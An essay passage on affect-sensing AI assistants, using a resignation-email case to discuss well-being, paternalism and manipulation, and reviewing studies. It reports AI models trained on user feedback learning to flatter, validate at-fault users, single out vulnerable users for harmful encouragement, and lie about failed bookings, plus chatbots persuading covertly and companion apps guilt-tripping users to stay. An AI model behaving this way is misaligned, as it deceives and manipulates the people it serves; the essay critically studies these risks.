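Arthur Graesser, a psychologist at the University of Memphis who worked on such tutors, told Education Week (2009) that they helped weaker learners more than high achievers, and only after about half an hour. "You don't want a tutor to get emotional too quick," he said. Many researchers have since built similar systems. *Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Fernández-Herrero, 2024) reviewed 30 studies of 27 of them.

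Sensing may suit tutoring because beginners often can't say what they don't understand, and repeatedly asking whether they are confused would interrupt their work. A tutor also gets quick feedback, since the student's next answer shows whether an extra hint helped, while an assistant that softens a resignation email gets no similar feedback.

Drowsiness detection in cars has a similar justification. Drivers may not notice that they are falling asleep, and they can't safely stop to answer questions. A drowsiness detector also has a narrower task than an emotional assistant, because it only has to decide whether to sound a warning. Someone at a keyboard can answer a question safely, so even a very good detector would not show that an assistant needs to sense its user.

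Glasses that help autistic children recognise emotions are even less relevant. They analyse the faces of people around the child and suggest what those people may be feeling. Even if the child benefited greatly, that would not be evidence that an assistant should sense its user's emotions.

### What a ring can add to a question

For an everyday assistant, sensing seems most promising where users lack the information themselves. Most of what a smart ring records happens while people are asleep, and they may not notice a gradual change over several weeks. Sensors might also help to time offers of help, or to estimate arousal when a user's words leave it unclear, but neither use has yet shown a clear benefit over asking. Asking works at least as well for learning how users feel now, why, and what help they want. It also works at least as well in a crisis, because a person's words are then far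 more informative than their pulse.

A better trial would give everyone a ring and the same chatbot, and choose at random whose readings the chatbot receives. Shimgekar and colleagues recommend something similar. Suppose the true benefit is the 2.3 points that they observed, on a scale where participants' scores had a standard deviation of 4.7. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it:

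n ≈ 16 ÷ (2.3 ÷ 4.7)² ≈ 67

The trial would have 134 participants, a little over twice as many as the MEM-STRESS study, so it would not be especially difficult to run. With participants' advance consent, the researchers could add a third group whose chatbot receives another person's readings. If this group praised the personalisation just as much, the praise would not be evidence that accurate readings matter.

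In the resignation case, the assistant learns very little from the ring that it couldn't learn by asking. The user probably knows they slept badly and would say so if asked. The ring would be more useful if it showed that their sleep had been getting shorter since they changed teams two months ago, a trend they might not have noticed. Even then, the assistant would have to ask whether the new team was the reason.

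## Should an assistant try to change how its user feels?

Even if a larger trial found that ring data helped an assistant reduce users' stress, it would not show that they were better off. Someone who feels calmer tonight but stays in a miserable job may be more stressed next year. Whether the assistant helped that person depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being or welfare.

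### Three accounts of well-being

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divides theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Suppose that in the resignation case the assistant soothes the user, who drops the idea and goes to bed.

According to hedonism, only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), proposed measuring pleasures by their intensity, their duration and their tendency to lead to more pleasure, among other things. Suppose that soothing the user makes the next three hours better by 2 units an hour, a gain of 6, but that the user then stays in the job, which makes every waking hour of the next six months worse by 0.1. At 16 waking hours a day for 180 days, the loss is 288. So without knowing about the job, even a hedonist has no reason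 to make the assistant aim to calm the user tonight.

Robert Nozick made the best-known objection to hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and thought that most would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay, so the refusal may partly reflect attachment to the life they already have. Still, soothing a user into feeling respected at work doesn't make their colleagues respect them more.

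According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. On the simplest version, an assistant makes the user worse off if it talks them out of the email they want. But they presumably also want to pay the rent. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, considered a version based on what people would want if they foresaw all the consequences and imagined them vividly. On that version, the assistant helps the user more by explaining the notice period than by soothing them.

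Parfit also warned about creating desires in order to satisfy them. In his example, someone gets you addicted to a harmless drug and then supplies it for life. You would have a strong desire every morning and satisfy it, but few people would think your life had improved. An assistant that made users need its reassurance and then provided it would be doing something similar.

On objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whatever they want or enjoy. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated. On these theories, a user is worse off if the assistant calms them by hiding something they ought to know, even if they sleep well and never discover it. It is hard to decide what belongs on the list. Peter Railton argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that nothing can be good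 for a person if it would not appeal to them at all even when they were rational and well informed. A company that designed an assistant around one list would apply it to millions of people who disagree about what matters.

### What unpleasant feelings are good for

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people seem foolish if they don't get angry when they should. If the manager has been taking credit for the user's work, the user's anger is unpleasant but correct, and it may finally make them act. Fear can be a warning that the manager will retaliate. Grief is harder to defend as useful, since nothing the bereaved person does will bring anyone back, but few people would take a pill to end it the day after a funeral, because they regard it as part of having loved someone.

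Guilt prompts people to apologise, and reassurance can remove that motive. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. On seven-point scales, those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher. The researchers measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and they chose fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

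Philosophers disagree about how far to defend anger. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it makes things worse for the angry person. Telling such a person to calm down for their own good means asking them to give up an accurate view of what happened. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Martha Nussbaum argues that ordinary anger includes a wish for payback, which doesn't undo the wrong, and that people do better to turn quickly to preventing future wrongs.

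Acute distress can also distort judgement. Seneca thought the best remedy for anger was delay. In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein described how anger, pain and craving crowd out people's other goals, so that they act against what they consider their own interests. Relieving the distress would then serve the user's own goals. However, Loewenstein also argued that calm people underestimate how strong feelings will affect them, so a user who is calm at breakfast may underrate how bad their evenings have become. The case for waiting until morning is that the user can compare both judgements before sending something that is hard to take back.

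### Overriding a choice for someone's own good

Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for that person's own welfare. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), opposed it for adults, with some exceptions. He thought a bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought others should warn the person and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

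Resigning is risky but not certain to end badly, so on Mill's view the assistant should mention the risk and write the email. A sensor reading of four hours' sleep and a raised pulse is very weak evidence that someone is too upset to reflect. Parents of newborn babies often sleep that little, and we still let them make their own decisions.

An assistant that openly refuses to write the email restricts the user very little, since they can write three lines themselves. Secretly weakening the draft interferes more because the user doesn't know there is anything to correct. Defenders of mild paternalism can cite cooling-off periods, which let customers cancel some contracts within a few days, but those rules are public and apply to calm customers as well as angry ones.

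### Changing the tone but not the content

One compromise is to let the assistant adapt its manner but not its substance. It could use shorter sentences, a slower pace or kinder words, but it would not withhold or slant facts, options or warnings. A designer could check a change by listing everything the assistant tells the user and does, then seeing whether the list stays the same when the inferred state changes. If a user asks for a resignation letter, adding "I'm sorry it has come to this" before the draft changes only the manner, but leaving out that they will lose a bonus by resigning this month changes the substance, even if the motive is kind. Shorter replies are a borderline case because shortening a reply usually means leaving something out.

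Even a change that passes this test can affect what people decide. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% preferred it.

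An assistant could tell a user that their savings will last three months or that the money will run out in three months. It has to choose some wording, so it can't avoid all influence on how the user feels, but it could describe important facts the same way whatever state it infers the user is in.

A neutral tone doesn't make slanted content safe, either. In a separate experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the AI's replies sounded human or machine-like. With both styles, people became surer that they were in the right when the AI endorsed them.

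### Does warmth make models less accurate?

Training a model to adopt a different tone can also alter what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Their instructions to GPT-4o, published in their 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to preserve every factual detail and change only the style.

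The researchers then tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions.

The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. In one of the paper's examples, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

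An affect-adaptive assistant might become warmest with sad users, for whom warmth did the most harm in this study. But those users expressed their sadness in their messages, so the result may not apply to distress that a system infers from a smart ring. The warm models were also always warm, whereas an adaptive assistant could be warm only when it seemed appropriate.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training itself, rather than the warmth, may make models less accurate. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations with the original replies, which had no added warmth, and found that accuracy often still fell. On one test of resistance to common falsehoods, Llama's score fell by 9 points whether its training replies were warm or unchanged.

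Ibrahim and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also trained three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The two studies also tested models differently. Shi and colleagues tested common falsehoods and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which leave a model little room to soften its answer. On open-ended general knowledge questions, two of their three models lost about 4 points more after warm training than after neutral training, while the third lost less. Warmth itself probably does reduce accuracy, but the effect varies between models, and some of the apparent effect comes from retraining.

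Shi and colleagues also trained models to match their tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm when users insisted on a false belief, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure, all three models scored higher with this training than when trained to be warm in every context. The Qwen model scored 0.51 instead of 0.22. This approach needed no sensor because the tone depended on what the user was asking.

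### What a model learns when feelings are the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a company used the fall in a user's pulse as the score. In the resignation case, the assistant might lower the pulse by six beats if it helped the user plan a talk with the manager, changed the subject to films, told the user that everyone at work must admire them, or didn't mention the lost bonus. All four would get the same score. Pulses also tend to fall when people sit still, so the assistant might learn to keep the user talking.

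Researchers have already used simulated feelings as a training reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model at the Chinese company Tencent to chat with simulated users, each played by another language model with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. The simulator updated the user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, after every reply, and the final score divided by 100 was the reward. The model's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models at the time, and it largely kept its ability in mathematics and coding. However, the same simulator supplied the scores in training and testing, so the model may have improved partly by learning to produce replies that this simulator scores highly.

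Almost a quarter of the simulated users (24.6%) privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model couldn't see who they were, and a simple example shows why that matters. Suppose a validating reply scores 90 with these users and 60 with everyone else, while a candid reply scores 40 and 70. If a quarter of users want validation, the average scores are:

Validating: 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 60 = 67.5

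Candid: 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 70 = 62.5

The model earns more by validating everyone, although three-quarters of users prefer candour.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they repeated the training with different shares of validation-seekers. They tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, and each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty made no measurable difference. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when the posters asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't ask. Standard tests of flattery and empathy didn't detect the change.

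Models trained without users who seek validation stayed close to the original model, so rewarding a model for making users feel better doesn't always teach it to flatter them. The result depends on what makes those users feel better, and a company can't easily choose users who are cheered up only by the truth.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise those users and encouraged only them, giving the others appropriate advice. When prompted to write out its reasoning, a model trained with 10% of users rewarding encouragement almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's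 well-being.

The remedies were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but could backfire. In a booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all.

The two studies differ in what the model could learn about its users. In the Williams study, vulnerable users could be identified from their messages, so the model could treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues' model had little information about its users and validated everyone more. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, their model became selective too. Readings of a user's state could therefore make it easier for a model to single out vulnerable people.

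Real products have had similar problems with ordinary ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that was trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, so in the resignation case it might have pushed the user to send the email. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed. The company released the update partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it, and began withdrawing it three days later.

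Meta reached a similar conclusion about its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and skipped it after clarifying questions. A model trained directly on those ratings would learn to flatter more and ask fewer questions, so the researchers used the ratings only to help select training examples. Their overall goal was still to increase engagement, which is also a poor measure of well-being.

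Newer models can do better. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on messages based on real conversations that tend to provoke flattery, false intimacy and similar behaviour. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. But the 26 models overall failed 54% of the checks for flattery. These rates don't show how often models flatter people in everyday use, because the researchers selected messages that had caused problems before.

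### What should the assistant aim for?

A company could instead reward what users endorse later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This is closer to Sidgwick's idea of informed desire. A user who later learned about the lost bonus would probably not endorse an assistant that had hidden it.

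But people often come to terms with whatever happened. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how they adjust their desires to what they can get. A user who stays in the job may be glad a year later, but might have been just as glad if they had left, so this satisfaction wouldn't show which choice was better. An assistant could also produce it by persuading the user that things had turned out well.

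The user's stated goal is a better guide because the company doesn't have to guess what is good for them. But it can be incomplete, as when a student has a chatbot do their homework but wants to learn the subject, an example from *Behavior Latticing* (2026). For that paper, Zhao, Yang and colleagues built an agent that observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, inferred their motives and proposed ways to help. Participants rated its proposals better at meeting their underlying needs than a comparison system's, and just as useful immediately. But the inferred motives scored somewhat lower for accuracy than a rival method's output, at 1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3.

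An assistant can check an inferred need by asking, "Do you want to leave, or do you want something at work to change?" The answer would give it more information than the ring could, and the user could still ask for the email. If the user asks for help calming down, the assistant can work toward that goal openly.

Users can also state goals in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Someone who knows they write rash emails at night could tell the assistant to hold any resignation email until morning. The assistant would be following the user's own rule, and it could apply that rule by checking the time, without sensing the user's emotions.

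## When does adapting to a person's state become manipulation?

An assistant is following instructions if it holds an email until morning because its user asked it to. If it noticed that the user was exhausted and chose that moment to try to change the user's mind, many people would call it manipulative. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from both giving people good reasons and forcing them, but they disagree about what manipulation is.

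Three variations on the resignation case show why the definition matters. An assistant might infer from the ring that the user is under strain and write in a soothing tone. It might wait until the user is exhausted and then offer a paid career-coaching plan. Or it might argue that the user should stay in the job, keeping or dropping each argument based on how the user's pulse responds.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and hidden influence

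Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a road sign warning of deer clearly isn't, and a vivid sales pitch for a mortgage is borderline. Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" vague because manipulation comes in degrees.

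This idea is hard to make more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that if manipulation has to bypass reason completely, hardly anything qualifies, not even guilt trips. But if it includes every influence other than a reason, people who dress up for a job interview are manipulating the interviewer.

Sunstein has since added trickery to the definition. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people's ability to make reflective choices. As an example, Sunstein mentioned having worked on a book for 15 years and said how sad it would be if nobody liked it, then admitted that this was manipulation.

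*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) also treats trickery as central to manipulation. On this account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be. For example, Jill is worried about losing her job, and Jack brings up the layoffs while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Everything Jack says may be true, but it is irrelevant to the decision. A sensor would make this easier by showing Jack when Jill was already anxious.

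Since this account depends on what the manipulator believes, a company that sincerely thought everyone needed its coaching plan might not be manipulating anyone, however it sold the plan. Noggle accepts such results but argues that sincere influence can still be wrong for other reasons. Nagging and peer pressure are harder for the account to explain, because they often seem manipulative without tricking anyone. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure short of coercion as manipulation.

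In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count an influence as hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The usual objection is that guilt trips are obvious but still manipulative. Defenders can reply that people who know someone is trying to make them feel guilty can allow for it, so if they give in, they have responded to a bad reason or to pressure rather than been manipulated.

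The accounts give different answers in the three variations:

| | Soothing tone | Offer timed for exhaustion | Argument adjusted to pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Probably not manipulative, if the user can still weigh the decision | Manipulative if the user is too tired to weigh the cost | Depends on whether the arguments help the user think |
| Trickery | Manipulative if the designer thinks the user is right to be upset | Manipulative if the seller wants the plan to seem better than it is | Manipulative if the designer prefers arguments that work to sound ones |
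| Hidden influence | Manipulative if it secretly exploits strain to change the decision | Manipulative unless the user knows the reason for the timing | Manipulative if it secretly exploits the user's reactions |

The timed offer looks bad on all three accounts, at least as a company would probably use it. The adjusted argument is harder to judge, because good debaters also watch people's faces and drop arguments that aren't working. But a raised pulse could mean that an argument made the user think, frightened them or annoyed them. An assistant that repeats whatever raises the user's pulse is choosing arguments for their effect, and a bad argument can have the same effect as a good one.

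It is also unclear who the manipulator would be. An assistant trained to lower users' pulses might learn tactics that nobody planned, and it may not have the kind of intentions that Noggle's account requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses, including dropping the intention requirement or saying that these systems manipulate only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method gives them good reasons. A related option is to hold designers responsible if they took too little care to avoid manipulative behaviour. This option seems most useful for sensing assistants, because it identifies someone who could have tested the system before selling it.

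Sunstein also objects to manipulation on welfare grounds, because people usually know more about their own circumstances, tastes and values than outsiders do. A ring might help a company guess when a user is easiest to persuade, but it wouldn't give the company this knowledge, such as whether the user can afford to resign.

### An experiment with hidden sensing

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it secretly receives its user's bodily signals. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through university channels. Each participant rated 20 statements about everyday topics, such as education and the cost of living, from 1 to 7, and picked four on which they had a clear opinion. In virtual reality, they then had a spoken conversation of six to eight minutes about each of the four with a chatbot that argued the opposite view.

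The headset contained a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured pupil size, so it looked and felt the same whether or not the chatbot received the data. In the sensed conversations, the chatbot received figures for how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with their resting averages. It was also instructed to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other conversations, it received neither the data nor these instructions.

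Participants first had two conversations, in varying order: one in which the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, and one in which it didn't. They didn't yet know that it could receive these signals. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would now read the signals, and they had one more conversation of each kind. In the second conversation without sensing, they therefore wrongly believed that the chatbot was reading their signals.

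Before disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 2.33 out of 7 without sensing and 3.75 with it, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After disclosure, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Wei and colleagues measured changes of opinion separately by comparing participants' agreement with each statement before and after the conversation. They excluded three conversations in which the participant started at the neutral midpoint. Across the whole study, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). They moved away from it in six conversations in each group. Sensing was associated with an average extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

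There was no evidence that disclosure changed this effect on opinions. But with only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a change, so it doesn't show that people remain just as open to influence once they know about the sensing. One participant's experience suggests why knowing might not help much. They knew the chatbot was using their signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

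### What caused the difference?

The chatbot that used sensing may have been more persuasive for reasons unrelated to how accurately it detected people's feelings. A question mark appeared in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% of the other version's, and its conversations were slightly shorter. Perhaps it was more persuasive because it made more assertions, a style that a designer could produce with one line of instructions and no headset.

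Before the main experiment, Wei and colleagues tested the data and the instruction separately. Five people supplied 63 remarks, each paired with a raised heart rate and the emotion they reported. Four researchers, who didn't know which version they were reading, then judged whether the chatbot's replies adapted to emotion. Of 252 judgements for each version, this many identified such adaptation:

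| | Instructed to use signals | Not instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Received signals | 251 | 7 |
| Received no signals | 38 | 18 |

The model visibly adapted only when it had both the data and the instruction to adapt. This doesn't show that it understood the data, because a model told to adapt to someone's heart rate will probably adapt to any figure it receives, even another person's. The study lacked a comparison chatbot with the same instructions but fake signals. If that chatbot were equally persuasive, the real readings would have added nothing, and the effect would have come from the instructions or the mere presence of numbers. There is some reason to expect this, because the headset updated heart rate only once a second and the model received little more than how much the rate varied. Even much better bodily data don't reliably identify emotions.

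If made-up readings can make a chatbot more persuasive, the practice still wouldn't be harmless, because a company could influence its users without a working sensor.

The effect of disclosure is also uncertain because participants were always told about the sensing halfway through. Average ratings, adjusted for sensing, rose from 2.84 in the first conversation to 3.24 in the second, then fell to 1.96 in the third and were 2.12 in the fourth. The sudden fall looks more like a response to disclosure than gradual boredom, but anything else that changed at the midpoint could have contributed. A better experiment would tell a random half of the participants about the sensing at the start. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Newer models might use the signals better, or they might argue so well without them that sensing adds less.

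On the hidden-influence account, the first sensed conversation has the main features of manipulation, although whether the chatbot exploited a weakness is debatable. The conversation is less clearly manipulative on Sunstein's account, because participants heard arguments of at most two sentences at a time, on topics they knew something about, and could reject them. One participant said that the chatbot made valid points but didn't change their mind because they already had a very strong opinion.

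### How much does personalisation add?

Much larger studies suggest that tailoring arguments to people usually makes little difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. To personalise the conversations, they gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, and trained others on such information together with details such as age, gender and party. A third method used the information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

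On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. Telling the model to give facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a large number of doubtful claims may be a greater risk to users than personalisation based on details such as age.

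The hidden-sensing result looks surprisingly large by comparison. A scale from 1 to 7 covers six points, so a shift of 0.57 is equivalent to this many points out of 100:

0.57 ÷ 6 × 100 = 9.5

Wei and colleagues' estimate is about 22 times the average gain from personalisation in the larger study. It is also larger than the 8.34-point shift in opinion after an entire conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' models when they were simply told to be persuasive. The comparison is rough because the scales and topics differ, but small experiments that find an effect often exaggerate it. The lower end of Wei and colleagues' confidence interval is equivalent to 1 point out of 100, which would fit the larger study much better.

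Sensing might still make a model more persuasive than a profile does, because a pulse can change after each argument, while the information Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models about people was fixed. An average can also hide large effects on a few people. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to single out the small minority of users who rewarded it for harmful advice. If exhausted people are much easier to persuade, sensing could affect them a lot without changing the average much.

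Voice assistants provide another channel for influence. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in which the topic was whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers either assigned the model a position or gave it none, but never told it to persuade anyone.

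Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model arguing "not far enough" moved 0.96 points in that direction on an 11-point scale. Those who heard the opposite case moved 0.38 points towards "too far". Even the model with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The study had no text version, so it doesn't show that speech is more persuasive than writing. The model also didn't sense anyone's feelings.

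Its results on flattery and validation are more relevant to sensing. Frantzi and colleagues used an AI judge to identify conversations in which the model protected the user's pride and avoided real challenge. Around nine in ten conversations fit this description. People in them felt better, thought the model agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions didn't change more than other people's. The study may have missed an effect on opinions because so few conversations lacked this behaviour, but it does show that how persuaded people feel can differ from how much their opinions change.

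This makes Wei and colleagues' measure of opinions more important than their ratings. Companies that ask users whether an assistant is pushy could miss influence that users don't notice. In the resignation case, a soothing conversation might feel supportive even as the assistant's arguments about job security change the user's decision.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

An app can put emotional pressure on a user openly and without a sensor. Suppose a user tells a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, that they are going to bed. The app might reply "You're leaving already?" or hint at a secret it was about to share, so that the user keeps chatting out of guilt or curiosity.

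The hidden-influence account has trouble explaining what is wrong with such an appeal, because a user can easily notice it. Noggle's account does better, because guilt is appropriate when someone has hurt a friend, but a user who closes an app to go to bed has done nothing wrong. The account that treats manipulation as pressure also fits, since the app makes leaving unpleasant without preventing it. Sunstein gives a similar example, a subscription that takes one click to start and repeated meetings to cancel.

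Sensing could make it harder for users to notice when an app uses guilt to keep them from leaving. An app that inferred loneliness from a user's voice could make them feel guilty about leaving only on days when they sounded lonely. The user might notice the guilt without realizing that it depended on how they sounded.

General-purpose assistants can also do this. The design code behind the EUDAIMONIA tests prohibits what Huang and colleagues call engagement hooks, tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. It also prohibits models from presenting themselves as a substitute for human relationships when a user is distressed or lonely. The 26 models failed 63% of the checks on this second rule, again on messages chosen to provoke violations. Failures were more common in multi-turn conversations, and extra reasoning time didn't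 reduce them.

The code allows informed adults to override its defaults, for example by asking for role-play. Someone who asks a companion to act as a clingy partner has agreed to the pretense. But if they say they really need to sleep, the companion should drop the role and let them go.

### But good teachers do this too

Teachers slow down when a pupil looks lost, and therapists wait for a good moment to raise a painful subject. They rarely say they are doing this, and few people consider it manipulation. If they may adapt to people's feelings, it seems an assistant may too.

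Noggle offers a good partial answer, which is that the same method can be therapy or manipulation depending on what it is meant to achieve. A psychologist who uses conditioning to help patients want what they already believe they should want is treating them. Describing starving children vividly so that someone gives their suffering the weight it deserves is moral persuasion. By the same reasoning, a tutor that senses frustration and offers an easier exercise is helping, as long as the pupil needs that exercise to learn. A therapist who senses loneliness and uses it to sell ten more sessions is manipulating the client.

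The relationship also matters, since pupils and therapy clients expect a response to how they feel. Sunstein similarly argues that people know advertisers want to sell them something and judge advertisements accordingly. An assistant's role is less clear, because users may treat it as a neutral helper even though the company behind it earns money from subscriptions, advertising or time spent in the app.

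Students can see a teacher watching them, so they can hide their confusion, watch the teacher in return and learn over months how the teacher reacts. This is much harder with an assistant that reads their heart rate through a ring. They can't feel which heartbeat changed the reply, and the assistant has no mannerisms that would show when it is reacting to them.

An assistant that adapts to a user's state with good motives can still be manipulating them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would think the friend was justified overall, but that an honest way of helping would have been better if one was available. An assistant can nearly always try the honest way first, by stating its concern and asking what the user wants.

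### Would the influence survive disclosure?

One proposed test is that an influence is acceptable if users wouldn't object to it after being told what the assistant sensed, and how and why that changed its behaviour. This works well for the timed sale, since "I'm offering you this plan now because you're exhausted, and exhausted people buy more" would put off most customers. Few people would mind being told "I've kept this short because you slept four hours."

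But "survive" could mean that the influence still works once people know about it, or that they still accept it. The first is a poor test because an influence that people can't resist even when they know about it would pass, though it is more worrying. A guilt trip often works on people who recognise it, and Wei and colleagues found no evidence that disclosure weakened the effect on opinions. Sunstein argues that a cinema couldn't make subliminal advertising acceptable by announcing it before the film. He thinks that in ordinary cases transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

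Some harmless influences would also stop working if their motive were disclosed. If a teacher tells a discouraged pupil "I'm praising this paragraph because you looked miserable", the praise no longer encourages the pupil, even if the paragraph is good and the pupil wouldn't have minded the motive.

A better test is whether the user would accept the influence after understanding it. This fits Sunstein's remark that people often feel justifiably betrayed when they find out they were manipulated. The test also allows for people who want help with self-control, such as Sunstein's imagined alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation.

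But the company would usually be guessing what users would accept, and it benefits from overestimating this. Some users would be grateful for a soothing tone, while others would find it patronising that data from a ring had prompted it. When the company is unsure, it can ask, preferably when the user isn't exhausted. Even if users accept the adaptation, it could still be manipulative, because people can get used to being steered, and an assistant could persuade them that the steering was for their own good.

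Disclosure also has to be specific enough for people to judge the adaptation. Wei and colleagues' participants learned which signals the chatbot could read, but not how those signals had changed any reply. A proper trial of the test would show people each adapted reply beside the one the model would have given without the signals, explain the purpose of the change, and ask whether they still accepted it. It should also measure their opinions again, since they might accept an influence that had changed their opinions more than they realised.

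In the resignation case, an assistant that suggests waiting until morning can easily add that the ring recorded only four hours of sleep. The user can then reply that they made up their mind weeks ago. An assistant that chose tonight to argue against resigning, because tired people give in more easily, could not disclose that reason without losing the user's trust.

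## Can people consent to having their states read?

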